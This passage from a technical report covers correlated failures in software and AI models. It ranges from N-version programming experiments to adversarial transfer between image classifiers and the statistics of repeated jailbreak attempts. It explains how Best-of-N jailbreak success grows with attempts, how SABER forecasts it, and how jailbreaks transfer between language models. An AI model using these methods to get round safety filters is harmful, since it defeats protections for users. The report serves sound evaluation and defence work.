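Some of the shared failures had an obvious common cause. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Other shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated. So comparing two programs' faults doesn't show how often they will fail together. Similarly, a shared architecture is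 neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the independence assumption was false for this particular program. They didn't claim that N-version programming is useless, and their data show that it helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some individual programs.

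#### The dispute

The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured casual classroom programming, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

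Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the students had tested their own programs and that the 200 tests were only a check for admission to the experiment. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that his test inputs may have been harder. They found no sign that the critics' study of six programs had tested independence, since it counted identical faults and independence concerns failures on the same input. They added that a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, later tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended and also rejected independence.

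This is Knight and Leveson's side of the argument, but they seem to be right on the central point. A better process might well reduce correlation. Showing that it does requires comparing joint failures under the two processes, and by their account nobody had done that.

Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most versions make the same error, since the system can detect a disagreement between different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when one is needed. A defender who compares several image classifiers must likewise decide whether to count disagreement as failure. If an altered photograph of a dog makes one model output "seal" and another "teapot", both models have failed, but the disagreement may trigger a human check. Joint success rates for untargeted attacks don't distinguish this case from one where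 both models output "seal".

### Programs written by language models

Coding agents, language models that write and test software with little supervision, make the 1986 experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. They ran these 48 programs on a million inputs, using the same definition of failure as in 1986.

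| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs had 3.7 times the expected number of coincident failures and the students' had ten times, but these totals are a misleading way to compare how correlated the programs were. About 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected for the agents' programs come from pairing one very unreliable program with the others. Within a single language, coincident failures ranged from 17 times the expected number for Python to 155 times for Pascal.

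Of the 21 programs that failed at all, 16 must have failed on exactly the same inputs, given the number of pairs with φ = 1 that Ron and colleagues report. These 16 include programs in all three languages. The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, θ is high on the inputs where the choice of circle changes the result, because so much of the population makes the same mistake.

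Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut it to about 0.3. Still, 68% of the possible trios never failed. The evidence comes from one specification, with one program per combination, and the models probably learned from much of the same text and code.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five samples for each combination. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they counted how often each pair failed on the same remaining tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than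 they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 71.8% did.

To measure the effect of this overlap, the same study compared each group's actual reliability gain from majority voting with the gain predicted if failures were independent. Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the predicted gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages or prompts made much less difference than mixing models.

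The prediction treats all ordinary and edge-case tests of a problem as equally difficult, so variation in difficulty accounts for some of the missing gain. A group with a higher fraction can also be less reliable. Groups from mixed models gained more from voting but solved 91% of problems, compared with 94% for groups of five programs from a single model. As with a strong and a weak attack method, the quality of the members can matter more than their diversity.

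### Models that share the same weak directions

The inputs in these software experiments were not designed to make the programs fail, whereas a transfer attacker uses the surrogate to decide how to alter the input. The result therefore also depends on whether changes that make the surrogate fail make the target fail too.

Let A be 1 if the attack fools the surrogate and B be 1 if it fools the target. Imagine retraining both models many times, so that the outcome on a given input can vary. The covariance of A and B then has two parts:

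Cov(A, B) = Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[Cov(A, B | x)]

The correlation between two networks' failures has two parts. The first is shared difficulty. The second is the networks' tendency to both fail or both withstand the attack on a given input, beyond what the input's difficulty explains. This second part is zero in the probability models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller, because they draw the versions independently. It may not be zero for two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, because those are not independent draws.

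The difficulty of the inputs alone can't explain why attacks transfer between models. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, separate attacks on two similar networks succeeded on every digit, but most of the resulting examples fooled only the network they were built on.

#### Gradient alignment

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. A model's loss is a number that rises as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the direction of change that raises it fastest. If the attacker takes a small step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

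ε · ‖∇ℓ_G‖ · S

Here ‖∇ℓ_G‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and S is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target could follow the target's gradient, for which S is 1. If S is 0.2, a step of the same size has a fifth of the effect. If the gradients are at right angles, a very small step has no effect.

Two models can fail on the same input because it is easy to attack on both and because their gradients point in similar directions. An input is easy to attack if a small rise in loss is enough to change the model's answer, or if the loss gradient is large. An input that is easy to attack on both models can still resist transfer if their gradients point in different directions.

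According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), this explanation of transfer began with Demontis and colleagues in 2019. They found that examples transfer better when the gradients of the surrogate and target are better aligned, and worse when the surrogate is more complex, meaning that its loss has many separate peaks and valleys. In the TRS paper, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on gradient similarity and the smoothness of the models.

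Smoothness matters because an attack moves the input some distance, and the gradient may change along the way. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the input. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model, where a direction that looks harmful at the start stays harmful for longer.

In this version of the bound, the guaranteed probability of transfer falls as √(2 − 2S) grows. This is the distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1 that start from the same point, where S is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The bound uses the lowest similarity found on any input and the sharpest curvature anywhere in the data, so a few unusual inputs can make it uninformative.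 It is more useful for identifying what helps an attack transfer than for predicting a success rate.

#### When the two factors conflict

Zhang and colleagues used smoothness and similarity to explain why adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, can either help or hurt transfer. Surrogates trained on slightly altered images produce examples that transfer better than an ordinary model's, but those trained on strongly altered images produce examples that transfer worse. In tests on two image datasets, stronger training alterations made the surrogate smoother but its gradients less like the target's. The gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity only while the alterations were slight.

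In experiments, four common ways of modifying training data or labels, such as blending two images or cutting out part of one, made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's and reduced transfer, even though some of them made the surrogate better at classifying ordinary images. Techniques that directly discourage large or rapidly changing gradients made surrogates smoother, but attacks from the smoothest surrogate didn't always transfer best. Combining a technique that favours smoothness with one that keeps the gradients similar to the target's gave the best results, including against three commercial image-recognition services.

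An attacker who wants a varied set of surrogates can train each one on differently modified data. This may make their failures less alike, but it can also make all of them less similar to the target. Similarity to an unseen target is also hard to optimise, because the attacker can't compute its gradients. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier large study of attacks in realistic settings, which concluded that the properties of surrogates interact too chaotically for any method except trial and error. They dispute some of its findings, including that adversarial training has no strong relation to transfer, but their own approach still relies on surrogate training methods that did well against models they could inspect.

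## Repeated attempts when inputs differ in difficulty

An attacker can make several attempts with a single surrogate and method, because many attacks involve chance and can give a different result each time they are run. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, makes small random changes to a forbidden request and resubmits it until the model complies or N attempts have failed. Every column of the success matrix then comes from the same procedure. If attempts on a given input are independent, the columns are correlated only because inputs differ in difficulty. This is the simplest kind of dependence, and researchers have studied it over thousands of attempts.

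### One input and the average over inputs

Let θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given input. N attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. If θ is 0.1, that probability is 35% after 10 attempts, 0.5% after 50 and 0.003% after 100.

The average failure rate over many inputs falls more slowly than the independence estimate predicts, because attempts tend to succeed early on the easy inputs and leave the hard ones. Suppose θ, the chance that a single attempt on a given input succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after N attempts is then 1/(N + 1), which is 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. The independence estimate uses the average success rate of 0.5 and predicts a failure rate of 0.1% after 10 attempts, but reaching that rate takes about 1,000 attempts.

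Earlier work on repeated jailbreaks found that the negative logarithm of the union rate over N attempts follows a power law, a·N^(−b). When the union rate is close to 1, that logarithm is almost the same as the failure rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed attacks with 159 harmful requests on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. The negative logarithm fell exponentially for each individual request, even where the average over requests followed a power law.

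They proved that both can be true only if there are enough very hard inputs. For large N, the average failure rate is proportional to N^(−b) if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1), and under mild conditions the converse also holds. The inputs still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and with that density their share of all inputs is proportional to N^(−b). Because the easy inputs have already been broken by then, the average success rate on one attempt is a poor guide to the failure rate after many attempts.

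Llama 3 8B was an exception because its failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the sampling budget, so the distribution of θ had no tail of very hard requests.

### The Beta model

To turn this into a forecast, one needs a distribution for θ. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). A smaller α puts more inputs near θ = 0, and a smaller β puts more near θ = 1. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives the union rate for N attempts:

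ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. For large N,

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The failure rate is therefore a power law with exponent α, as the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues requires.

If the first j attempts on an input fail, the next succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j), so each failure lowers the estimated chance of success on that input. The average success rate is α/(α + β), and φ between any two attempts on the same input is 1/(α + β + 1).

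The exponent α determines how quickly the failure rate falls with more attempts. Halving the failure rate takes about 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 2.4 times as many when α is 0.81 and 76 times as many when α is 0.16. Both values come from the paper's fits to real attacks.

### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

No model is necessary if N is no larger than the number of attempts already made. Suppose M attempts on an input include k successes. A random subset of N attempts contains at least one success with probability

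1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. The average over inputs is the union rate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use this formula to evaluate jailbreak defences. It can't forecast beyond M attempts.

Forecasting success over a larger number of attempts N as 1 − (1 − θ)^N, with each input's θ estimated as k/n from k successes in n attempts, is unreliable for the inputs that matter most, those with small θ. An input with θ = 0.01 has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. Its estimated θ is then zero, and so is the forecast, however large N is.

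SABER, the method in the *Statistical Estimation* paper, avoids this by fitting α and β to all the counts together. With n attempts on each of K requests and kᵢ successes on request i, it maximises

ℓ(α, β) = Σᵢ log B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) − K log B(α, β)

A count of zero then counts as evidence that θ is small, without fixing it at zero. The version that usually performed best starts from the measured union rate at n attempts and uses only α to extrapolate:

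ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

The test covered 159 harmful requests and all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. The researchers made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then applied SABER to 100 of them to predict the union rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest was about 6, compared with a mean of 12.04 for the method that uses k/n.

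The same fit can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three examples based on 200 attempts per request, SABER predicted that the union rate would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts are more sensitive to errors in α because they use 1/α as an exponent.

Testing more requests can give a more precise estimate of α than testing each one more often. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

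The fits also explain why the best attack for one attempt may not be the best for many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a language model trained to write jailbreaks did better than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted parameters give the trained attacker an average success rate of 0.27 and a φ of 0.63, compared with 0.15 and 0.28 for the random changes. The random changes succeed less often, but on a wider range of requests.

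Nine of the twelve combinations passed a goodness-of-fit test for the Beta distribution. The paper attributes the other three failures to borderline results or to an excess of requests on which the attack almost always or almost never worked. Schaeffer and colleagues had to add a third parameter to the standard two-parameter curves to set the maximum. The standard curves extend up to θ = 1, but on most models even the easiest request had a success rate of only about 0.01 or 0.1.

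### The same mean and correlation with different union rates

The average success rate and φ don't determine the union rate, as two earlier examples with ten attempts showed. The table adds a Beta population with the same average of 0.2 and φ of 0.25, and extends the comparison to 100 attempts.

| Population | Union, 2 attempts | Union, 10 attempts | Union, 100 attempts | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
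| θ is 0 on half the inputs and 0.4 on the rest | 0.320 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |
| θ follows Beta(0.6, 2.4) | 0.320 | 0.641 | 0.900 | 0.004 |
| θ is 1 on one input in 17 and 0.15 on the rest | 0.320 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.059 |
| Independence estimate | 0.360 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.0000001 |

The three populations agree at two attempts because the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds depends only on the averages of θ and θ², which the mean and φ fix. With three attempts, that chance also depends on the average of θ³, and with N attempts it depends on the averages of all powers up to θ^N. Pairwise data do not determine the averages of powers above θ².

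If attempts on each input are independent, every population with the same mean and φ has a union rate between those of the first and third populations. The lower limit follows from the quadratic in θ that meets the curve (1 − θ)^N at θ = 0 and is tangent to it at θ = 0.4. This quadratic is never below the curve between 0 and 1, so its average over a population is at least that population's average failure rate. The quadratic's average depends only on the mean and φ, so it is the same for all these populations, and in the first population it equals the average failure rate. The first population therefore has the highest average failure rate and the lowest union rate. A similar quadratic gives the upper limit.

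An analyst who knows only these two numbers can therefore conclude that at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 49.7% to 81.5% of inputs. For 100 attempts, the range is 50% to almost 100%. Fitting a Beta distribution to the two numbers gives a single estimate within the range, but its precision comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Inputs that never yield

The plain Beta model implies that every input yields eventually, so its union rate always approaches 1. A target may instead refuse some requests every time, for example because a filter blocks them. The *Statistical Estimation* paper gives a version for this case, in which a share π of inputs has θ = 0 and the rest follow a Beta distribution:

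ASR(N) ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α))

The union rate now levels off at 1 − π. Statisticians call this a zero-inflated model. The population with half its inputs immune is a special case, with π = 0.5 and θ = 0.4 for the rest.

For many requests, all of a hundred attempts fail. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests, with and without SAGE, a defence that tells the target to assess a request before answering it. They used two attacks, one that added random character noise and one that used a fixed encoding of the request as code. The table compares each attack's union rates with the independence estimates calculated from its success rate per attempt.

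| Target | Defence | Attack | Success per attempt | Independence estimate, 100 attempts | Observed union, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | character noise | 11.3% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | character noise | 4.3% | 99% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAGE | code encoding | 4.7% | 99% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAGE | code encoding | 1.8% | 83% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAGE | code encoding | 0.2% | 20% | 15% |

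The independence estimate is too high in every row, and for Qwen2.5-7B it is almost four times the observed rate. But a request isn't necessarily immune just because 100 attempts on it fail. Even with θ as high as 0.03, there is about a 5% chance that all 100 fail.

The Qwen2.5-7B row shows how much this uncertainty matters. One explanation is that 78 requests are immune and the other 22 have an average θ of about 0.08. The union rate would then stay at 22% however long the attacker continued. A plain Beta distribution with α ≈ 0.07 and β ≈ 4.1 matches the same two percentages, but it implies a union rate of about 45% after 10,000 attempts. The full set of counts might make one explanation more likely, but distinguishing a θ of zero from a θ of one in 100,000 would require more attempts.

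### The dispute over the power law

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the failure rate doesn't follow a power law. Biroli uses a trap model from the physics of glass, in which a jailbreak succeeds when the model's response happens to cross a barrier between safe and unsafe text. The barrier's height is −log θ, which Biroli assumes is approximately normally distributed across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law would need, so the failure rate falls increasingly faster than a power law.

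The local exponent is the percentage by which the failure rate falls when the number of attempts, N, rises by 1%. It is constant under a power law, so measuring it at different values of N can show whether the failure rate follows one. Biroli made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, using random noise against two small Qwen2.5 models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000.

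Some of this drift is compatible with a Beta distribution, whose local exponent, roughly αN/(N + β), also rises at first. But β was at most about 16 in the SABER fits, and with that value the exponent reaches 95% of its final level by 300 attempts, so it could hardly rise by another 40% afterwards. The evidence against a fixed exponent is therefore fairly strong for this attack and model.

Biroli also fitted both models to data from at most 100 altered versions of each request and extrapolated to 10,000. The Beta model's predicted failure rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger. The trap model's predictions were wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both. When the attacker samples one response per altered prompt, the trap model's curve depends on only two quantities, the mean and spread of the barriers, so extra flexibility doesn't explain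 why its predictions were more accurate.

If the true exponent keeps rising, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate the attacker's success. That fits SABER's results, in which nine of the twelve main predictions were too low. The practical effect can be small. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and beyond that fewer than one request in a thousand should still have resisted every attempt.

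Biroli also disputes a report by Halder and colleagues that the failure rate eventually switches from a power law to an exponential. With a finite set of P requests, the overall failure rate is the average of P exponentials. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest request, the curve becomes (1 − θ_min)^N / P. This switch would happen in any finite test set. The switch came later when Biroli used larger subsets of the 400 requests, as this explanation predicts. The unusually fast fall that Schaeffer and colleagues saw on Llama 3 8B may have the same cause.

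Immune requests would make the failure rate level off, whereas the rising exponent in Biroli's model makes it fall faster than a power law. Because a judge's false positives accumulate over many attempts, Biroli repeated the analysis counting only successes that two judges agreed on. Under this rule, 43 of the 400 requests to the larger model never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. The trap model predicted the failure rates to within about 5% on average without including any immune requests. Finding many requests that never succeeded is therefore not enough to show that some have θ = 0.

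All of this evidence comes from random-noise attacks on small open-weight models. Biroli doesn't claim that the statistical model applies to attacks that improve a prompt step by step, and it may not hold for a target whose filter reliably blocks certain requests.

### Different methods and surrogates

The same formulas apply to different methods or surrogates if these are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two columns of the success matrix does not change the probabilities. Surrogates picked at random from a large pool of similar models meet this condition, and θ is then the share of the pool that would succeed on an input, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. The condition also holds if an attacker picks a method at random before each attempt, in which case θ is the average of the methods' success probabilities on that input.

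A fixed list of named methods usually doesn't meet the condition, because some are stronger than others and some have more in common. The Beta model also can't represent methods that succeed on different inputs, because its φ is always positive. One method's curve can be a poor guide to another's. Against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, 100 attempts with character noise broke 3 of the 100 requests, while 100 attempts with the code encoding broke 67. A zero-inflated fit to the character-noise results alone might suggest that nearly every request is immune.

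The exact formula for subsets still works for a fixed list of M tested methods, but it only gives how often at least one of N methods succeeds if the attacker picks them at random from that list. For the invented matrix of methods A, B and C, it gives 83.3% for two methods, which is the average of 50% for A with B and 100% for each of the other two pairs. It doesn't identify the best pair or predict what an untested fourth method would add.

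Repeating a single method can also violate the assumptions. Attempts are not independent if the attack uses each failure to choose its next prompt. They are also not independent if the attack samples several responses to the same altered prompt, because those responses share whatever made the alteration good or bad. Biroli shows that, for a given request, several responses to one altered prompt are at least as likely to all fail as the same number of responses that each use a fresh alteration.

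In the extreme case, all the attempts are identical. Zhang and colleagues found this in their own tests. Their code encoding produced the same prompt every time, and they had initially switched off the target's random sampling, so a hundred recorded attempts gave no more information than one. They reran the tests with sampling on and recommend checking how many distinct responses each request produces. A low number doesn't always mean the tests were set up wrong, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

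## Measured overlap between surrogate models

Surrogate models are not interchangeable, so the overlap between their results has to be measured. Studies of this overlap measure at least three different quantities, and a pair of models can score high on one and low on another.

### Three measures of overlap

Suppose an attacker sends the same 100 altered images to two classifiers, X and Y, which sort pictures into ten categories.

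| | Fools Y | Doesn't fool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fools X | 24 | 16 |
| Doesn't fool X | 6 | 54 |

On 6 of the 24 images that fool both, the classifiers output the same wrong label.

Let aᵢ be 1 if input i fools X, and bᵢ be 1 if it fools Y. The joint rate, the share of inputs that fool both, is then

joint = (1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

In the example, the attack fools X on 40% of images, Y on 30%, and both on 24%. Independence would predict 12% for both, and the correlation coefficient φ is 0.53.

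The same-answer rate is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With sᵢ equal to 1 if their outputs match,

same-answer rate = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

The two models chose the same wrong label in 6 of 24 cases, or 25%. Two classifiers picking at random among the nine wrong labels would match 11% of the time. The same-answer rate matters for targeted attacks and for voting systems, because two models with different wrong answers can't together outvote a third.

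An attacker choosing what to send cares more about how well success on one model predicts success on the other:

P(Y fooled | X fooled) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Of the 40 images that fool X, 24 (60%) also fool Y, compared with 10% of the images that do not fool X. The rate is higher in the other direction, with 80% of the images that fool Y also fooling X.

Sometimes the surrogate gives a score instead of a yes or no, such as the average harmfulness of its responses to a jailbreak. Researchers then often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that an input that works on the target has a higher surrogate score than one that doesn't, counting ties as half:

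AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a random input that works on the target, and s⁻ is the score of a random input that fails. Suppose three prompts that work on the target score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the surrogate, and two that fail score 0.5 and 0.1. The working prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

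Two models can score high on one of these measures and low on another. If an attack fools each model on 90% of inputs, independently, the joint rate is 81%, yet the outcome on one model doesn't help predict the outcome on the other. AUROC can also be high when transfer is very rare. If 1% of prompts work on the target, and a cutoff on the surrogate's score keeps 80% of those and 20% of the rest, only about 4% of the prompts above the cutoff will work.

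### Two surrogates that agree 80% of the time

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) asked whether an attacker could know in advance whether a particular adversarial example would fool a particular target. Earlier studies had reported averages over many examples, which Katzir and Elovici considered of little use to an attacker who must not fail. Their example is someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom a 20% chance of detection is too high.

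The attacker had nearly every advantage, because the surrogate and the targets had the same architecture, training data and training procedure, and differed only in their random starting weights. The first experiment tested 100,000 adversarial examples, 100 from each of 1,000 handwritten digits, on 100 targets. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets.

The starting digit affected how many targets an example fooled much more than the alteration did. The share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all examples, but on average only 0.02 among examples made from the same digit. Under the Eckhardt–Lee formula, a standard deviation of 0.18 and a mean of 0.08 give a φ of about 0.44 between two targets that receive the same example. In a repeat of the experiment with small colour photographs and a larger network, examples fooled 36% of the targets on average. The standard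 deviation was 0.45 overall and 0.19 among examples made from the same photograph.

Next they trained a second surrogate in the same way and attacked both with identical settings. This gave pairs of examples made from the same photograph, one for each surrogate, which they tested on 100 targets. In 80% of cases, both examples in a pair fooled the target or both failed. The figure was 82% when an example counted as fooling the target only if the target output the same wrong label as the surrogate.

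Agreement of 80% may sound high, but it depends on how often the attack works. If examples from each surrogate succeed in a share r of cases, two unrelated surrogates agree in

r² + (1 − r)²

of cases. That is 50% when r is 0.5 and 82% when r is 0.1. An attack that never worked would produce perfect agreement.

Katzir and Elovici recognised this problem and recalculated agreement without the examples that fooled no model. Agreement fell to 27%, or 14% by the stricter count. They concluded that transfer depends heavily on the surrogate's random starting weights and that an attacker couldn't predict it with their own surrogate. But this calculation has the opposite bias, because it excludes cases in which both surrogates correctly indicated that an input was hard.

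The paper doesn't give the surrogates' success rates for this experiment, but its two agreement figures limit what those rates could have been. The surrogates disagreed in 20% of all cases. These made up 73% of the cases kept, so the kept cases were about 27% of the total, and those where the surrogates agreed were about 7%. If the two surrogates did equally well, each succeeded in at most 17% of all cases, which is all of that 7% plus half of the 20%. Two unrelated surrogates with that success rate would agree 71% of the time, so φ for the actual pair was at most about 0.3. The same calculation for the stricter count gives at most 0.14.

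This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. A correlation of that size doesn't help the person at the airport, but it could help an attacker who can choose from thousands of inputs and loses little when one fails. The attack they used also produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where slight differences between models can change the outcome. Stronger alterations might transfer more predictably.

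The last experiment tested the digit examples on random forests, which combine many decision trees. The examples fooled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the neural networks. The correlation between the share of networks an example fooled and the share of forests it fooled was only 0.24. An attacker who ranked inputs by difficulty using a collection of neural networks would therefore learn rather little about which inputs fool a forest, even though most do.

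### Easy and hard photographs

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the same kind of variation across more varied models. They used seven image classifiers, ranging from AlexNet to two vision transformers, and the 19,025 photographs in a standard test set that all seven classified correctly. They attacked every photograph on every model with three methods, then checked whether the altered images fooled each of the other six models. This gave each photograph 42 chances to transfer per method.

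The methods differed greatly in strength. Based on the totals in the paper, a photograph averaged about 28 successful transfers out of 42 with MI-FGSM, 9 with PGD and 6 with CW. PGD takes small gradient steps like MI-FGSM but without momentum, while CW searches for the smallest alteration that works. The mean across the three methods was about 14. Many photographs had between 10 and 20 transfers, but 585 had fewer than 5 and 1,743 had more than 25.

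If these transfers had been independent, the average for a photograph would have had a standard deviation of at most 1.6, and practically none of the 19,025 photographs would have had an average below 5 or above 25. The photographs don't account for all of the extra spread, though. An alteration built on one model is tested on six targets, and an unusually strong one may fool several of them whatever the photograph.

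About half of the photographs changed label on at least one model after ordinary noise or a change in contrast. Adversarial examples made from these photographs transferred much more often. Transfers were also more common when a classifier's second most likely label for the original photograph was nearly as probable as its first, with a correlation of 0.42 to 0.58 depending on the attack.

Most studies on this dataset test a sample of the photographs, typically 1,000. To see how much the choice of sample affects the transfer rate, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size. When they created adversarial examples with PGD on the larger transformer and tested them on AlexNet, the transfer rate ranged from 28.1% to 40.4%, with an average of 34.2%. They report that the largest gap for any pair of models was 12.5 percentage points, but their results for attacks from AlexNet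 on SqueezeNet include a gap of 13.6 points.

These gaps overstate the typical sampling error because they compare the samples with the highest and lowest rates out of 10,000. A rate of 34% measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so ordinary sampling error would put the two extremes about 11 points apart, while 95% of samples would be within 3 points of the average. Because the same photographs tend to be easy for many models, a sample with too many easy ones raises the rates for many pairs of models at once, and testing more models doesn't average the error away.

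Non-random selection has a far larger effect. For the same attack from the transformer on AlexNet, the transfer rate was 1.7% on the tenth of photographs with the clearest original label and 88.2% on the tenth with the least clear. Two studies that filtered their images differently could report rates this far apart for the same attack. The gap was smaller for MI-FGSM, a stronger attack, which had rates of 80.6% and 98.9% on the same two groups.

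Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out very easy and very hard photographs, which reduced the largest gap between samples to 7.6 points. This may make benchmarks easier to compare, but it is a poor way to estimate risk. Those photographs are the main source of the correlation between models, so a success matrix without them will make independence look more accurate than it is.

### Jailbreak transfer among 20 language models

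Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's success on one model predicts its success on another. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They measured a prompt's strength on the surrogate by its average score, and counted it as a success on the target if at least one of the ten responses scored 0.5 or higher.

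They also measured how similarly the models represent text, using 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest internal representations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of instruction-neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. If two models shared 60 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, their similarity would be 60/140, or 0.43.

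Averaging the AUROC over both directions reduces the 380 ordered pairs of models to 190 values. No pair with highly similar representations had a low AUROC, so high similarity was a good sign for the attacker. Pairs with low similarity varied widely, and in some of them an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other very well. A defender therefore can't rely on low similarity to prevent transfer.

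The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Angell and colleagues also chose to compare the models at whichever layer best predicted transfer, so the relationship may be weaker for models they didn't test.

Some of the predictive power probably comes from the prompts themselves, because every model received the same fixed set. Clever jailbreak strategies work on more models than clumsy ones do, which raises the AUROC even for models with little else in common. Averaging the two directions also hides cases where one model predicts another well but not the reverse.

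A separate experiment provides better evidence that similarity itself matters. Three surrogates were trained to imitate target models' answers to harmless instructions. The surrogates' representations became more like the targets', and jailbreaks that were strong against the surrogates transferred more often.

### Shared wrong answers to ordinary questions

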